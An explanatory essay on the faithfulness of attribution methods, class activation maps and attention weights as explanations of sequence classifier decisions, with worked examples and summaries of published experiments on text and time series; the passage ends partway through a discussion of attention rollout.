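# Whether attention and saliency maps faithfully explain sequence classifier decisions on unseen inputs

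## Sequence classifiers, heat maps and faithfulness

A sequence classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to assign a label to an ordered series of items, such as the words of a text, the readings of a sensor or the letters of a DNA string. Most of the accurate ones are neural networks, and a reader can learn almost nothing from a network's trained parameters about why an input got its label. Developers therefore often show a heat map next to the label. A heat map, or saliency map, gives each position of the input a score, usually drawn as colour over the words or along a plot of the readings. Developers offer it as the reason for the decision, but it may or may not reflect what the classifier used.

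### From a sequence to a class score

Arras, Horn and colleagues (2017), in *What is relevant in a text document?*, trained a network to sort posts from internet discussion groups into twenty topics, such as space, medicine and computer graphics. The network first replaces each word with an embedding, a list of 300 numbers chosen so that words with similar meanings get similar lists. It then slides 800 filters along the post, each covering two neighbouring words and responding strongly to some combination of meanings. The network keeps only each filter's strongest response, wherever in the post it occurred. A weighted sum of those 800 numbers gives a score for each topic, and a function called softmax turns the twenty scores into probabilities. The network classified about 80% of 7,532 test posts correctly.

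GunPoint is a standard small example of time series classification. *Deep learning for time series classification* (Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues, 2018) used it to illustrate heat maps. Two actors either draw a replica gun from a hip holster, aim it for a second and put it back, or make the same motions with a pointed finger. The classifier receives a curve showing the horizontal position of the actor's right hand over time and has to identify which movement it records. Both networks that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues examined classified nearly every curve correctly.

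Recurrent networks, one-dimensional convolutional networks and transformers all end in class scores like these, but they combine information across positions differently. A recurrent network reads the sequence in order and updates a state, $h_t = g(W_{in}x_t + W h_{t-1})$, which combines the current item $x_t$ with a summary of everything before it. It computes the class scores from the last state or from an average of all the states. A one-dimensional convolutional network slides short filters along the sequence, as in the newsgroup example. Training sets the filter values to whatever best separates the classes; a filter with the values ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ would compute a moving average. The network then pools each filter's responses by taking their maximum or average over all positions, and computes the scores from the results. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each position and repeatedly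 updates it with a weighted average over all positions. It computes these weights, called attention weights, afresh for each input.

### What a heat map claims

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat a heat map as a claim that some parts of the input mattered more than others to the model's decision. The claim is local, meaning it concerns one decision on one input. When Arras and colleagues colour the word "weightlessness" in a post about space, they are claiming that the network relied on that word in that post. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues colour the steep stretches of a GunPoint curve and leave the plateau blank, thereby claiming that the network did not use the plateau, where the hand is still for a second.

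Any such heat map also rests on the assumption that the parts of the input contribute independently, so that each can have its own score. Jacovi and Goldberg state this assumption without endorsing it, and networks need not satisfy it. If a classifier reacts only when "not" and "good" appear together, how to divide the credit between the two words is a matter of convention.

An attribution method is any procedure that computes a heat map from a model and an input. Below, $f(x)$ is the model's score for the class in question and $x_i$ is the input at position $i$. In a text, each position holds an embedding, and the scores of its entries are usually summed to give one score per word.

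The *gradient*, $\partial f/\partial x_i$, measures how quickly the class score changes when $x_i$ changes slightly. It takes little compute, but it can be zero for an input that affects the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a one-variable network, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$. Its output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays constant, so at $x = 2$ the gradient is zero and the only input gets no credit for the increase.

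*Input times gradient*, $x_i \cdot \partial f/\partial x_i$, also accounts for the input's size. The products add up exactly to the output for a linear model without a constant term, but generally not for a network. In the example just given, the score is still zero.

*Integrated gradients*, the remedy that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the actual input:

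$$\text{score}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\cdot\int_0^1 g_i(z_t)\,dt$$

Here $z_t$ is the point a fraction $t$ of the way from the baseline to the input, and $g_i(z_t)$ is the gradient for position $i$ at that point. The baseline stands for the absence of information; for text it can be an all-zero embedding. The scores always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. With a baseline of 0, the input in the example gets a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output.

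*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) redistributes the class score backward through the network, layer by layer, to the input. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) gives a basic rule in which a neuron $k$ with relevance $R_k$ passes the share $R_k \cdot a_i w_{ik} / \sum_h a_h w_{hk}$ to each neuron $i$ that feeds it, where $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_{ik}$ is the weight of the connection. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. Bach and colleagues point out that this conservation does not determine the map, because they can construct a rule that satisfies it but gives every input relevance of the same sign as the output, so no input can count as evidence against the label.

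*Occlusion*, the most direct method, replaces the value at position $i$ with a neutral one, reruns the model, and scores the position by the drop in the class score, $f(x) - f(x_{\text{without } i})$.

*LIME* (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) uses only a classifier's inputs and outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, delete random subsets of words from a text, record the classifier's output for each altered copy, and fit a simple linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The linear model's weights form the heat map. Each weight predicts how much the output will change if its word is deleted, which can be checked by deleting the word and running the classifier again. In an example from *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023), the word "Posting" has a weight of 0.15 in a text that a classifier labels atheist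 with probability 0.58, so deleting the word should lower the probability to 0.43.

*SHAP* (Shapley additive explanations) borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Imagine revealing the positions of the input one at a time, in random order. The score of position $i$ is the average change in the output at the moment of its reveal:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

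Here $F$ is the set of all positions, and $f(S)$ is the model's expected output when only the positions in $S$ are known. Even a text of twenty words has over a million subsets, so in practice the software samples them. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) proved that these are the only additive scores with three properties they considered desirable, and that LIME gives the same scores with a particular weighting of the copies.

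Correctly computed maps can disagree, even when they explain the same prediction. Take $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ with the input (1, 3) and the baseline (0, 0). Sundararajan and colleagues note that integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, the smaller value, which fixes the output, while the Shapley rule gives each input one half. The choice of baseline can also change the map. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, work through $f = x_1x_2$ at (1, 1). Integrated gradients splits the credit equally from the baseline (0, 0) but gives all of it to $x_2$ from the baseline (1, 0). Neither result is wrong, since each explains the change in output from a different baseline. These disagreements are a good reason to be wary of claims that a decision has only one correct heat map.

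Attention weights and class activation maps are by-products of the network's ordinary computation on the input, and they exist only for certain architectures.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used to reach its decision, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers routinely confuse the two and that this is dangerous. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give that judge.

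They also invent a heat map to show that a map can help people without being at all faithful. It highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who see these maps will be better at spotting the classifier's mistakes, because the sensible-looking maps go with the correct answers. But the highlights have nothing to do with how the classifier decided.

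That case is fictional, but guided backpropagation, a real method, comes close to it. It is a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, and it produces crisp, attractive maps of images. Sarpong and Commey recount an experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, who replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers. The maps hardly changed, so they can't show much about what the trained networks had learned.

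The opposite case, a map that looks wrong and is faithful, comes from Ribeiro and colleagues. They trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on posts kept out of training. LIME's map for one post put weight on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are scraps of the message header and have no connection with religion. A reader might well have concluded that LIME was broken. But "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those are in the atheism group, so a classifier that wants accuracy has every reason to use it. It is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. When Ribeiro and colleagues removed many such features by hand and retrained, accuracy on the held-out posts fell to 88.6%, which fits the view that the original classifier had been living off them.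 (That is evidence about the classifier as a whole; it does not certify the map of any single post.)

Stripping the headers does not remove the problem. Arras and colleagues stripped them, but the name "henry" still counted as strong evidence for the space group in a simpler word-counting classifier they trained for comparison. Of the name's 201 occurrences in the training posts, 79% are in that group.

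Because of cases like these, Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness. People need an explanation because they don't know how the model decided, so they can only judge whether the map matches their own idea of a good reason. With time series, they often can't judge even that. Theissler, Spinnato and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable AI for Time Series Classification*, observe that anyone can check a heat map that highlights a rooster's comb in a photograph, but a time series often means nothing to a person without expertise in its field.

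It is less clear what should replace human judgement, because nobody can directly check a map against a network's true reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests each rely on one of three assumptions. Some assume that two models that make the same predictions reason in the same way, so their maps should match. Others assume that a model reasons similarly about similar inputs that get similar outputs, so the maps for those inputs should be similar too. The rest assume that the parts of the input contribute independently, as mentioned above, and check whether erasing the highlighted words changes the decision. Each assumption is disputable, so a map may fail a test because the assumption is wrong, even if the map is faithful.

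Jacovi and Goldberg also conclude that because an explanation is simpler than the model it explains, it loses information and will always differ from the model on some input. Finding one such input therefore proves little. They propose asking how faithful a method is, for which models and tasks, and in which regions of the input space.

### Three kinds of unseen input

"Unseen" can mean several things here, and results for one kind of unseen input need not hold for another.

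A held-out input comes from the same source as the training data but was not used in training. Machine-learning researchers ordinarily call such inputs test data. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues drew the published GunPoint maps for the training curves, so those maps do not cover even held-out inputs.

A shifted input comes from another domain, a later period, or a kind of case that the training data never contained. Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages about Christianity and 819 about atheism and ran their newsgroup classifier on them. Its accuracy was 57.3%, when guessing would give 50%. The hand-cleaned version, which had scored lower on held-out posts, reached 69.0%. Held-out and shifted inputs are not always clearly distinct. For instance, the test posts used by Arras and colleagues come from the same newsgroups as the training posts but from a different period.

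Researchers can test a map by deleting or replacing parts of a real input, but the altered input may resemble nothing in the training data. Sarpong and Commey give a minimal example in which two features always have equal values in the data. Blanking out one feature of the input (1, 1) produces (1, 0), which never occurs in training, so training did not determine how the model responds to it. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this concern in 2017. A score may drop after a deletion because the deleted part mattered, or only because the network is reacting to an unusual input. They could find no empirical test to distinguish these explanations, so they turned to mathematical axioms instead. The problem also affects how some maps are made, since occlusion, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients all compute their scores by running the model on altered inputs. Attention weights and class activation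 maps are computed without altered inputs, though tests of them often use such inputs.

Even if a heat map is faithful on one input, what it shows may not carry over to other inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues stressed that features that matter near one input may not matter across the model as a whole, and vice versa. Suppose the map that highlights "Posting" is perfectly faithful for the newsgroup post it explains. It is then a good reason to suspect that the classifier's 94% accuracy may not hold on web pages. But web pages have no message header, so the classifier's decisions there must have some other basis, which the map of the post doesn't show.

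## What a class activation map measures

*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced the class activation map, or CAM, for photographs. Other researchers adapted it to time series, and Ismail Fawaz and colleagues used it to draw their GunPoint maps. A CAM needs a network that ends with a convolutional layer, then global average pooling, which averages each filter's responses over all positions, then one linear layer that computes the class scores. Of the nine networks that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues compared, only a plain convolutional network (FCN) and a residual network (ResNet) end this way, but they were also the two most accurate.

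### An exact split of the class score

Let $A_m(t)$ be the response of filter $m$ in the last convolutional layer at position $t$, let $T$ be the number of positions, and let $w_m^c$ be the weight that links filter $m$ to class $c$. The network computes the class score as

$$z_c = b_c + \sum_m w_m^c \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_t A_m(t)$$

where $b_c$ is a constant, the bias. Swapping the order of the two sums gives

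$$z_c = b_c + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \mathrm{CAM}_c(t), \qquad \mathrm{CAM}_c(t) = \sum_m w_m^c A_m(t)$$

The class score is the average of the class activation map over all positions, plus the bias. Zhou and colleagues set the bias to zero because it had little or no effect on accuracy.

For example, a last layer with two filters and four positions might have responses $A_1 = (0,3,1,0)$ and $A_2 = (1,1,2,0)$ and class weights $(2,-1)$. The map is then $2A_1 - A_2 = (-1,5,0,0)$, which averages 1. The network computes the same number by averaging each filter first, which gives 1 for both, and then applying the weights to get $2\cdot 1 - 1\cdot 1 = 1$. Position 2 supplies all the evidence for the class, and position 1 supplies a little against it. At position 3 both filters respond, but their contributions cancel.

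A class activation map splits the class score exactly among the positions of the last convolutional layer, without approximation or altered inputs, which is a stronger guarantee than most attribution methods offer. The derivation doesn't use the training data, so the split is equally exact for training, held-out and shifted inputs, whether the decision is right or wrong. But the guarantee doesn't extend to the input readings or words, and it applies to only one trained network. A second training run may produce different filters and a different map.

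Whether a CAM shows each position's contribution to the score also depends on the pooling. The newsgroup network of Arras and colleagues keeps each filter's maximum instead of its average. With the numbers above, its score would be $2\cdot 3 - 1\cdot 2 = 4$, with 6 from position 2 and −2 from position 3. The CAM formula would still give −1 to position 1, which contributed nothing.

Zhou and colleagues instead drew a box around the part of the map above 20% of its maximum and checked whether the box enclosed the object in the photograph. Their best network, trained only on image labels, failed on 37.1% of test images, close to the 34.2% of an older network trained on hand-drawn boxes. That is a good result for finding objects, but not evidence of faithfulness. Draelos and Carin (2020) point out in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*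 that a network may recognise trains by the tracks, in which case a faithful map has to highlight the tracks and miss the train.

### Evidence that also favours a rival class

A classifier picks the class with the highest score, so the margin between scores decides the label. Suppose a rival class has the weights $(2,-2)$. Its map is $(-2,4,-2,0)$ and its score is 0. Subtracting the rival's map from the first gives $(1,1,2,0)$, whose average is the margin of 1. The first class's map peaks at position 2, but that position does little to separate the classes because its values in the two maps are 5 and 4. The difference between the maps is largest at position 3.

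*Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found this in bird photographs. The blue grosbeak and the grandala both have blue bodies and differ mainly in wing colour. The map for "blue grosbeak" covers the body and looks nearly identical to the map for "grandala" on the same picture. The paper's method instead explains $z_c - \gamma z_d$, where $d$ is a similar class and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the comparison. With $\gamma = 1$ this is exactly the margin. The default, $\gamma = 0.6$, gives $(0.2, 2.6, 1.2, 0)$ in the example and leaves the peak at position 2, so it only partly removes the shared evidence. The measured gain was also modest. On one set of bird pictures, blanking the top 5% of pixels cut the true class's lead over the most similar class by 0.192 with Finer-CAM and by 0.174 with the ordinary map.

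The subtraction has to come before any clean-up, such as setting negative values to zero, which software commonly does. Zeroing them first turns the two maps into $(0,5,0,0)$ and $(0,4,0,0)$, and their difference, $(0,1,0,0)$, has its peak back at position 2. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about subtracting two finished maps.

Another reason to prefer the difference map is that a single class's map depends partly on an arbitrary feature of the weights. Softmax probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so subtracting the same vector from every class's weights changes no probability on any input. Here, subtracting $(2,-2)$ from both classes' weights leaves $(0,1)$ and $(0,0)$. The predictions and the difference map stay the same, but the map for the first class changes from $(-1,5,0,0)$ to $(1,1,2,0)$. All of this concerns only the final weights, so it applies to sequences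 as well as photographs. A two-class problem like GunPoint has only one difference map to draw.

### From the last layer back to the input

Colour over a stretch of a curve doesn't prove that the network used that stretch, though a reader will assume it did. Each last-layer position has its own receptive field, the part of the input that can affect it, and this may extend beyond the coloured stretch.

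If a network slides its filters one step at a time, the receptive field of its first layer equals the filter length, and each later layer with filters of length $k$ adds $k-1$ steps. The ResNet in *dCAM* (Boniol, Meftah and colleagues, 2022) has three blocks, each with filters of length 8, 5 and 3, so its receptive field is $1 + 3\cdot(7+4+2) = 40$ time steps. In RacketSports, one of the paper's datasets, a series is 30 steps long, so a position near the middle of the last layer can depend on the whole series. In EigenWorms, a series has 17,984 steps, and 40 steps are about 0.2% of it. The receptive-field objection can therefore be decisive for a short series and negligible for a long one, even with the same architecture. A shallower network reduces the problem, since the plain network in *dCAM*, with five layers of length-3 filters, has a receptive field of only 11 steps.

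A wide receptive field can displace a highlight as well as blur it. If training produces a filter that responds to a spike 15 steps earlier, the map will highlight a position 15 steps after the spike. The reader will then look in the wrong place, even though the map still splits the score exactly across positions.

The receptive field is an upper limit, and a position may depend on only a small part of it. *FAME* (Zhang and Günther, 2026) tested image networks by changing an image in up to 500 small steps to push the response at one position of the last feature map towards zero, then recording which pixels had changed. In a 101-layer ResNet, some positions of the 7 × 7 map depended on a local part such as a bear's ear, and others on much of the body and the background. In a fairly shallow face-recognition network, positions depended on roughly the pixels beneath them, but in deeper ones,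 positions along the top edge depended on the centre of the face. The evidence is a few pictures, with no measurement of how often this happens, but it contradicts the usual assumption that a last-layer position represents the patch of image beneath it. I expect the direction of the result to hold for time series, since stacking layers widens the receptive field in the same way, but *FAME* did not test any.

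This weakens the claim of Ismail Fawaz and colleagues that their GunPoint networks did not use the plateau. The last-layer positions over the plateau contributed little, but positions over the neighbouring steep stretches also take input from part of it, and the map attributes any resulting contribution to the steep stretches. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues also noted that earlier researchers, using a different kind of classifier, had found the lowering of the arm to be the most informative moment, and that their own maps highlight it for some of the curves. This agreement is some reason to think the moment is informative, but it is weaker evidence about what these two networks did with it.

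Image networks usually shrink the picture, so the map has to be enlarged again. Zhou and colleagues interpolated maps of 13 × 13 or 14 × 14 cells to the size of the photograph. They removed layers from some networks to get finer grids, which gave better bounding boxes. Many time series networks avoid this enlargement because they pad the ends of the series and keep its full length up to the last layer. Enlargement is still needed in any one-dimensional network that shortens the series.

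Rescaling affects nearly everyone who uses these maps. In *Look Into the LITE in Deep Learning for Time Series Classification*, Ali Ismail-Fawaz (not the Hassan Ismail Fawaz of the GunPoint maps), Devanne and colleagues (2024) rescale each map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. This turns $(-1,5,0,0)$ into $(0,1,\tfrac16,\tfrac16)$. The position that counted against the class now looks unimportant, and the two positions that contributed nothing appear to contribute a little. The rival's map $(-2,4,-2,0)$ becomes $(0,1,0,\tfrac13)$, and its second most prominent position is now one where neither filter responded. The average of a rescaled map no longer equals the class's score, and a class with a score of 0 gets a peak as bright as the winner's.

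It's risky to read a network's confidence from the colours of its class activation map. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues compared maps on Meat, a dataset of infrared spectra of chicken, pork and turkey, where ResNet reached 97% accuracy and FCN 83%. ResNet's maps had sharper contrasts between red and blue, and the researchers took this to mean that ResNet separates relevant from irrelevant regions with higher confidence. However, they had smoothed the maps for display, and a map shows how a score divides over positions, not how sure the network is.

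### One map for several channels

Many time series have several channels, such as the three gyroscope and three accelerometer readings in RacketSports. An ordinary one-dimensional network mixes all the channels in its first layer, so its class map has a single time axis. Boniol and colleagues show maps for two badminton strokes, a smash and a clear. Each map marks a time window across all six channels but does not show which sensor mattered.

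The obvious fix is to slide the filters over each channel separately and get one map per channel. The trouble is that such a network never compares channels with one another, so it can't learn a class that depends on two of them together. Boniol and colleagues proposed dCAM, which keeps the comparison:

1. Arrange the $D$ channels in a square of $D$ rows, each row holding all the channels in a different rotation, and train a network whose filters span a whole row.
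2. After training, feed in the same series many times with its channels in random order (they used 100 orders) and compute the class map each time.
3. For each channel $d$, place $p$ in the order and time $t$, average the map values to get $\bar M_{d,p}(t)$.
4. Score channel $d$ at time $t$ by the variance of $\bar M_{d,p}(t)$ over the places $p$, multiplied by a term $\mu(t)$ proportional to the average over all channels and places.

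The idea behind the variance is that an unimportant channel's position in the order won't matter. This is sensible, but the products of a variance and an average do not add up to the class score, so dCAM no longer splits that score exactly. It is an estimate and needs testing like any other.

Boniol and colleagues tested dCAM on artificial series with known patterns, using newly generated test data. They scored the maps by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 when a map ranks every point of the inserted patterns above all other points. In one task, series of one class contained two inserted patterns, in different channels and at different times. With ten channels built from star-brightness curves, the ordinary map scored 0.07, dCAM with a ResNet 0.38, the separate-channel map 0.92 and a random map 0.02. Only one channel in ten held a pattern at any moment, so even a map with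 perfect timing would score only about 0.1 once copied to all ten channels. The ordinary map therefore had the timing mostly right but did not show which channel held the pattern.

In the harder task, both classes contained patterns, and the class depended on whether two patterns occurred at the same time. With ten channels, dCAM scored 0.43, while the ordinary and separate-channel maps both scored about 0.03, barely above random. However, the separate-channel network had an accuracy of only 53% on two equally common classes, so it had not learned the task and its map had no learned pattern to show. dCAM had the same problem with 100 channels, where its network reached 56% accuracy and its maps scored 0.004. The scores therefore reflect the quality of the classifier as well as the faithfulness of the map.

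### Evidence that lies in frequency

Some classifier decisions don't depend on any particular moment in the input. To show this, Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2026), in *Time series saliency maps*, built a small network by hand. Its inputs are pure waves, near 1 Hz for one class and near 4 Hz for the other. One filter passes frequencies below 2.5 Hz and another passes those above. The network sets negative responses to zero, averages the rest, and uses the two averages as the class scores. Because the researchers designed every part, they know exactly how it decides.

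Kechris and colleagues computed integrated gradients over time and found points highlighted at regular intervals, with no indication of why those points mattered. The class activation map for this network follows directly from the formula. Each class has a weight of 1 on its own filter and 0 on the other, so the map is the filter's response with the negative half of each cycle removed, which leaves a row of equal humps. The average of the map is the class score. No hump matters more than another, and shifting the wave along the time axis moves them all without changing the decision. The classes differ in how far apart the humps are, which a map that scores single positions cannot represent. When they applied integrated gradients to the signal's frequencies instead, the method attributed the decision entirely to the 1 Hz component for one class and the 4 Hz component for the other.

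A hand-built network can only prove that the problem is possible, but Kechris and colleagues also examined a trained one, which estimates heart rate from a wrist sensor. Deleting the top 3% of frequency components changed the estimate by 66 beats per minute on average, and deleting the top 3% of time points changed it by 10. The comparison somewhat favors frequencies, because most of a pulse's signal is concentrated in a few of them and no single reading carries much. That concentration also makes frequencies the better units for explaining such a network. However, the user has to choose the units in advance, and Kechris and colleagues warn that a poor choice still yields clean-looking maps. Another option is to score each frequency at each moment, as *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026) does for sleep recordings. Its maps are more compact than those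 from an earlier frequency-masking method, although the earlier method did well on faithfulness scores.

### Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and the part of the image behind a wall

Grad-CAM extends the class activation map to networks without the pooling-and-linear ending. It replaces the weight $w_m^c$ with the average gradient of the class score with respect to filter $m$'s responses:

$$\alpha_m^c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A_m(t)}, \qquad \text{Grad-CAM}_c(t) = \max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_m \alpha_m^c A_m(t)\Bigr)$$

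If a network ends in average pooling and one linear layer, the gradient is $w_m^c/T$ at every position, so averaging it loses no information. Before clipping, Grad-CAM then equals the class activation map up to a constant factor. This holds for the last convolutional layer of a standard time series ResNet.

Grad-CAM's averaging can distort the map when the network skips the pooling and gives each position its own weight, as some time series networks do. For example, if a filter has responses $(0,3,1,0)$ and position weights $(2,0,2,0)$, its true contributions to the score are $(0,0,2,0)$. The average weight is 1, so Grad-CAM returns $(0,3,1,0)$, which peaks at a position whose weight is zero.

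Draelos and Carin identified this fault and proposed HiResCAM, which multiplies each response by its own gradient before summing over filters:

$$\text{HiResCAM}_c(t) = \sum_m \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A_m(t)}\, A_m(t)$$

The map is input times gradient, with the last convolutional layer as the input. Draelos and Carin prove that if the network ends in a single fully connected layer, the map at the last convolutional layer consists of exactly the terms the network adds up to get the class score, apart from the bias. This is because everything after that convolutional layer is then linear. The proof does not apply to networks with two or more fully connected layers, or to maps at an earlier convolutional layer. The algebra is the same in any number of dimensions, so the result also holds for sequences.

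Their experiments, by contrast, are all on images. They measured the distance between each map and the true last-layer contributions for 20 kinds of object. HiResCAM's distance was zero, as the proof guarantees, while Grad-CAM's ranged from 0.63 to 3.03 across the objects and two networks. On the same chest scan and with the same network, Grad-CAM sometimes highlighted the heart or the body wall for a lung abnormality where HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. They also showed crowd workers 250 pairs of maps. For 18 of the 20 kinds of object, the workers chose Grad-CAM's map more often than HiResCAM's as the one better focused on the object. Their preference for the less faithful map is an example of the confusion between plausibility and faithfulness that Jacovi and Goldberg warned about.

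Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) demonstrated this fault in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*. They permanently set to zero the weights leading from the lower nine of the fourteen rows of the last convolutional layer in VGG16, an image classification network, so the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows, 24% of its area, could not affect the output. The network still learned to put the right label among its top five guesses for 87.0% of photographs, compared with 90.4% without this change. They then made two sets of 100 pictures, with each picture showing two animals of the same kind, one in the part of the image the network could use and one in the part it could not.

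Any highlight in the hidden strip is an error, however credit should be divided. Taimeskhanov and colleagues divided the size of the map in that strip by the size of the whole map, measuring size as the square root of the summed squares. Grad-CAM scored about 22% on both sets, and five of its variants scored between 18% and 33%. A uniform map would score 49%, so these methods favoured the visible part, but they also highlighted an animal that had no influence on the label. EigenCAM, at 52% and 56%, did no better than a uniform map. HiResCAM scored zero. Grad-CAM had earlier passed the test with randomised weights that guided backpropagation failed, so a method can pass that test and still make this error.

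None of these papers includes a version of the experiment on sequences. The problem arises because a single coefficient per filter applies to every position, including positions the rest of the network ignores, and it would arise the same way in a one-dimensional network that gives each position its own weight. It can't arise with a true class activation map, because average pooling gives all last-layer positions the same weight, so the network can't ignore some of them and use others.

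HiResCAM got a perfect score, but its maps were blank over the bottom 61% of the image, although only 24% was hidden. The other 37% could affect the label, because pixels there lie within the receptive fields of last-layer positions higher up. HiResCAM attributed the effect of those pixels to the higher positions, so enlarging the map to the size of the image placed it over the wrong pixels. The same would happen in a time series network with a wide receptive field. Even if its map divides the class score perfectly, a stretch of the curve that the map leaves blank may still have affected the decision.

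## What attention weights measure, and the argument over whether they explain

A class activation map relies on average pooling, which counts every position equally. Many text classifiers instead learn how much each position should count. These attention weights look like a heat map because they are never negative, add up to 1 and are specific to each input. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, concluded that the weights mostly do not explain the classifier's predictions. Within months, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) disputed half of the argument in *Attention is not not Explanation*. Much of the dispute depends on the difference between a word's attention weight and its contribution to the class score.

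### A weight and a contribution

Attention pooling takes five steps:

1. An encoder turns the words into vectors $h_1, \dots, h_T$, known as hidden states, one for each position.
2. A small trained function gives each hidden state a relevance score $r_t$.
3. Softmax turns the relevance scores into attention weights, $\alpha_t = \exp(r_t)/\sum_s \exp(r_s)$.
4. The network averages the hidden states using these weights.
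5. The output layer multiplies the average by a vector $\theta_c$ for class $c$, which gives the class score.

The last two steps are both linear, so the network could just as well apply $\theta_c$ first and average afterwards. Leaving out the bias, the class score is

$$z_c = \sum_t \alpha_t e_t, \qquad e_t = \theta_c \cdot h_t$$

where $e_t$ is the class evidence at position $t$. If every weight equals $1/T$, this is the formula for average pooling, and $e_t$ is the class activation map. A position's contribution to the score is the product $\alpha_t e_t$, but a heat map of attention shows only $\alpha_t$.

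Here is an example with three tokens (words or pieces of words) and a score of 0.56:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Class evidence | 0.1 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Contribution to the score | 0.06 | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| Score after removing the token | 1.25 | −0.06 | 0.73 |

Token 1 gets 60% of the attention but supplies almost none of the score, while token 2 gets half as much attention and supplies ten times as much of the score. For the last row, we assume that the network renormalises the remaining weights to add up to 1. Without token 1, they become 0.75 and 0.25, and the score rises to 1.25.

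The score rises even though token 1's evidence is positive, because that evidence, 0.1, is below the average of 0.56 and so lowered the average. In general, removing position $t$ and renormalising changes the score by $\alpha_t(z_c - e_t)/(1-\alpha_t)$. Setting token 1's weight to zero without renormalising would instead lower the score to 0.50. The sign of a token's effect can therefore depend on how the tester removes the token, just as the credit assigned by integrated gradients depends on the baseline.

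Scaled attention supplies the missing factor by multiplying each weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight. If the output is the score $z_c$ and the other weights stay fixed, that gradient is $e_t$, and scaled attention equals the contribution exactly. If further nonlinear layers follow the pooling, scaled attention is only a local estimate of the contribution. Some researchers use the gradient of the class probability instead of the score. This gradient measures how much more the position supports this class than the classes in general, so evidence that also supports another likely class largely cancels out.

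### Hidden states already contain their neighbours

Even an exact split of the score among hidden states need not be a split among words. Amini and Kosseim (2022), in *How (Un)Faithful is Attention?*, imagine a classifier that separates texts about sports from texts about fruit, and give it the text "football is life". Only "football" indicates the topic. But an LSTM encoder, a common type of recurrent network, may learn to carry this information over to the hidden state at "is". The attention can then fall on "is", so the heat map highlights a word that has nothing to do with sport. An encoder that processes each word alone cannot move information between words.

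Transformers mix information across positions in every layer, and each layer has several attention heads, each with its own set of weights. A head's output at position $i$ is $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$, where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight on position $j$ and $f(x_j)$ is a linear transformation of the vector there. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed replacing the weight with the length of the whole term, $\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$, so that a large weight on a short transformed vector gives a small value.

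This explained a puzzling finding about BERT, a widely used text transformer. Earlier researchers had found that its heads put very large weights on the separator token at the end of a passage, yet changing those weights did not affect its predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT on 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs and found that separators with larger weights tended to have shorter transformed vectors (rank correlation −0.69). For most other tokens, weight and length were almost unrelated (−0.06). Value norms correct for vector size, but they have no sign and do not depend on the class. If the lengths in the example matched the size of the evidence, the norms would be 0.06, 0.60 and 0.10, and token 3 would look like support.

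Attention rollout instead deals with the mixing by tracing the weights back through the layers to the input (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020, *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*). Each layer also copies its own input forward through a residual connection. To account for this, rollout replaces each layer's matrix of attention weights $A$ with $\tfrac12 A + \tfrac12 I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, and multiplies the resulting matrices together, as described in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022).

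Suppose a classifier pools two positions with weights 0.1 and 0.9. In the layer below, position 1 attends only to itself, while position 2 puts 0.8 of its attention on position 1 and 0.2 on itself. After the half-and-half correction, position 2 draws 0.4 from position 1 and 0.6 from itself. Rollout therefore gives position 1 a score of $0.1 + 0.9 \cdot 0.4 = 0.46$ and position 2 a score of 0.54, compared with pooling weights of 0.1 and 0.9.

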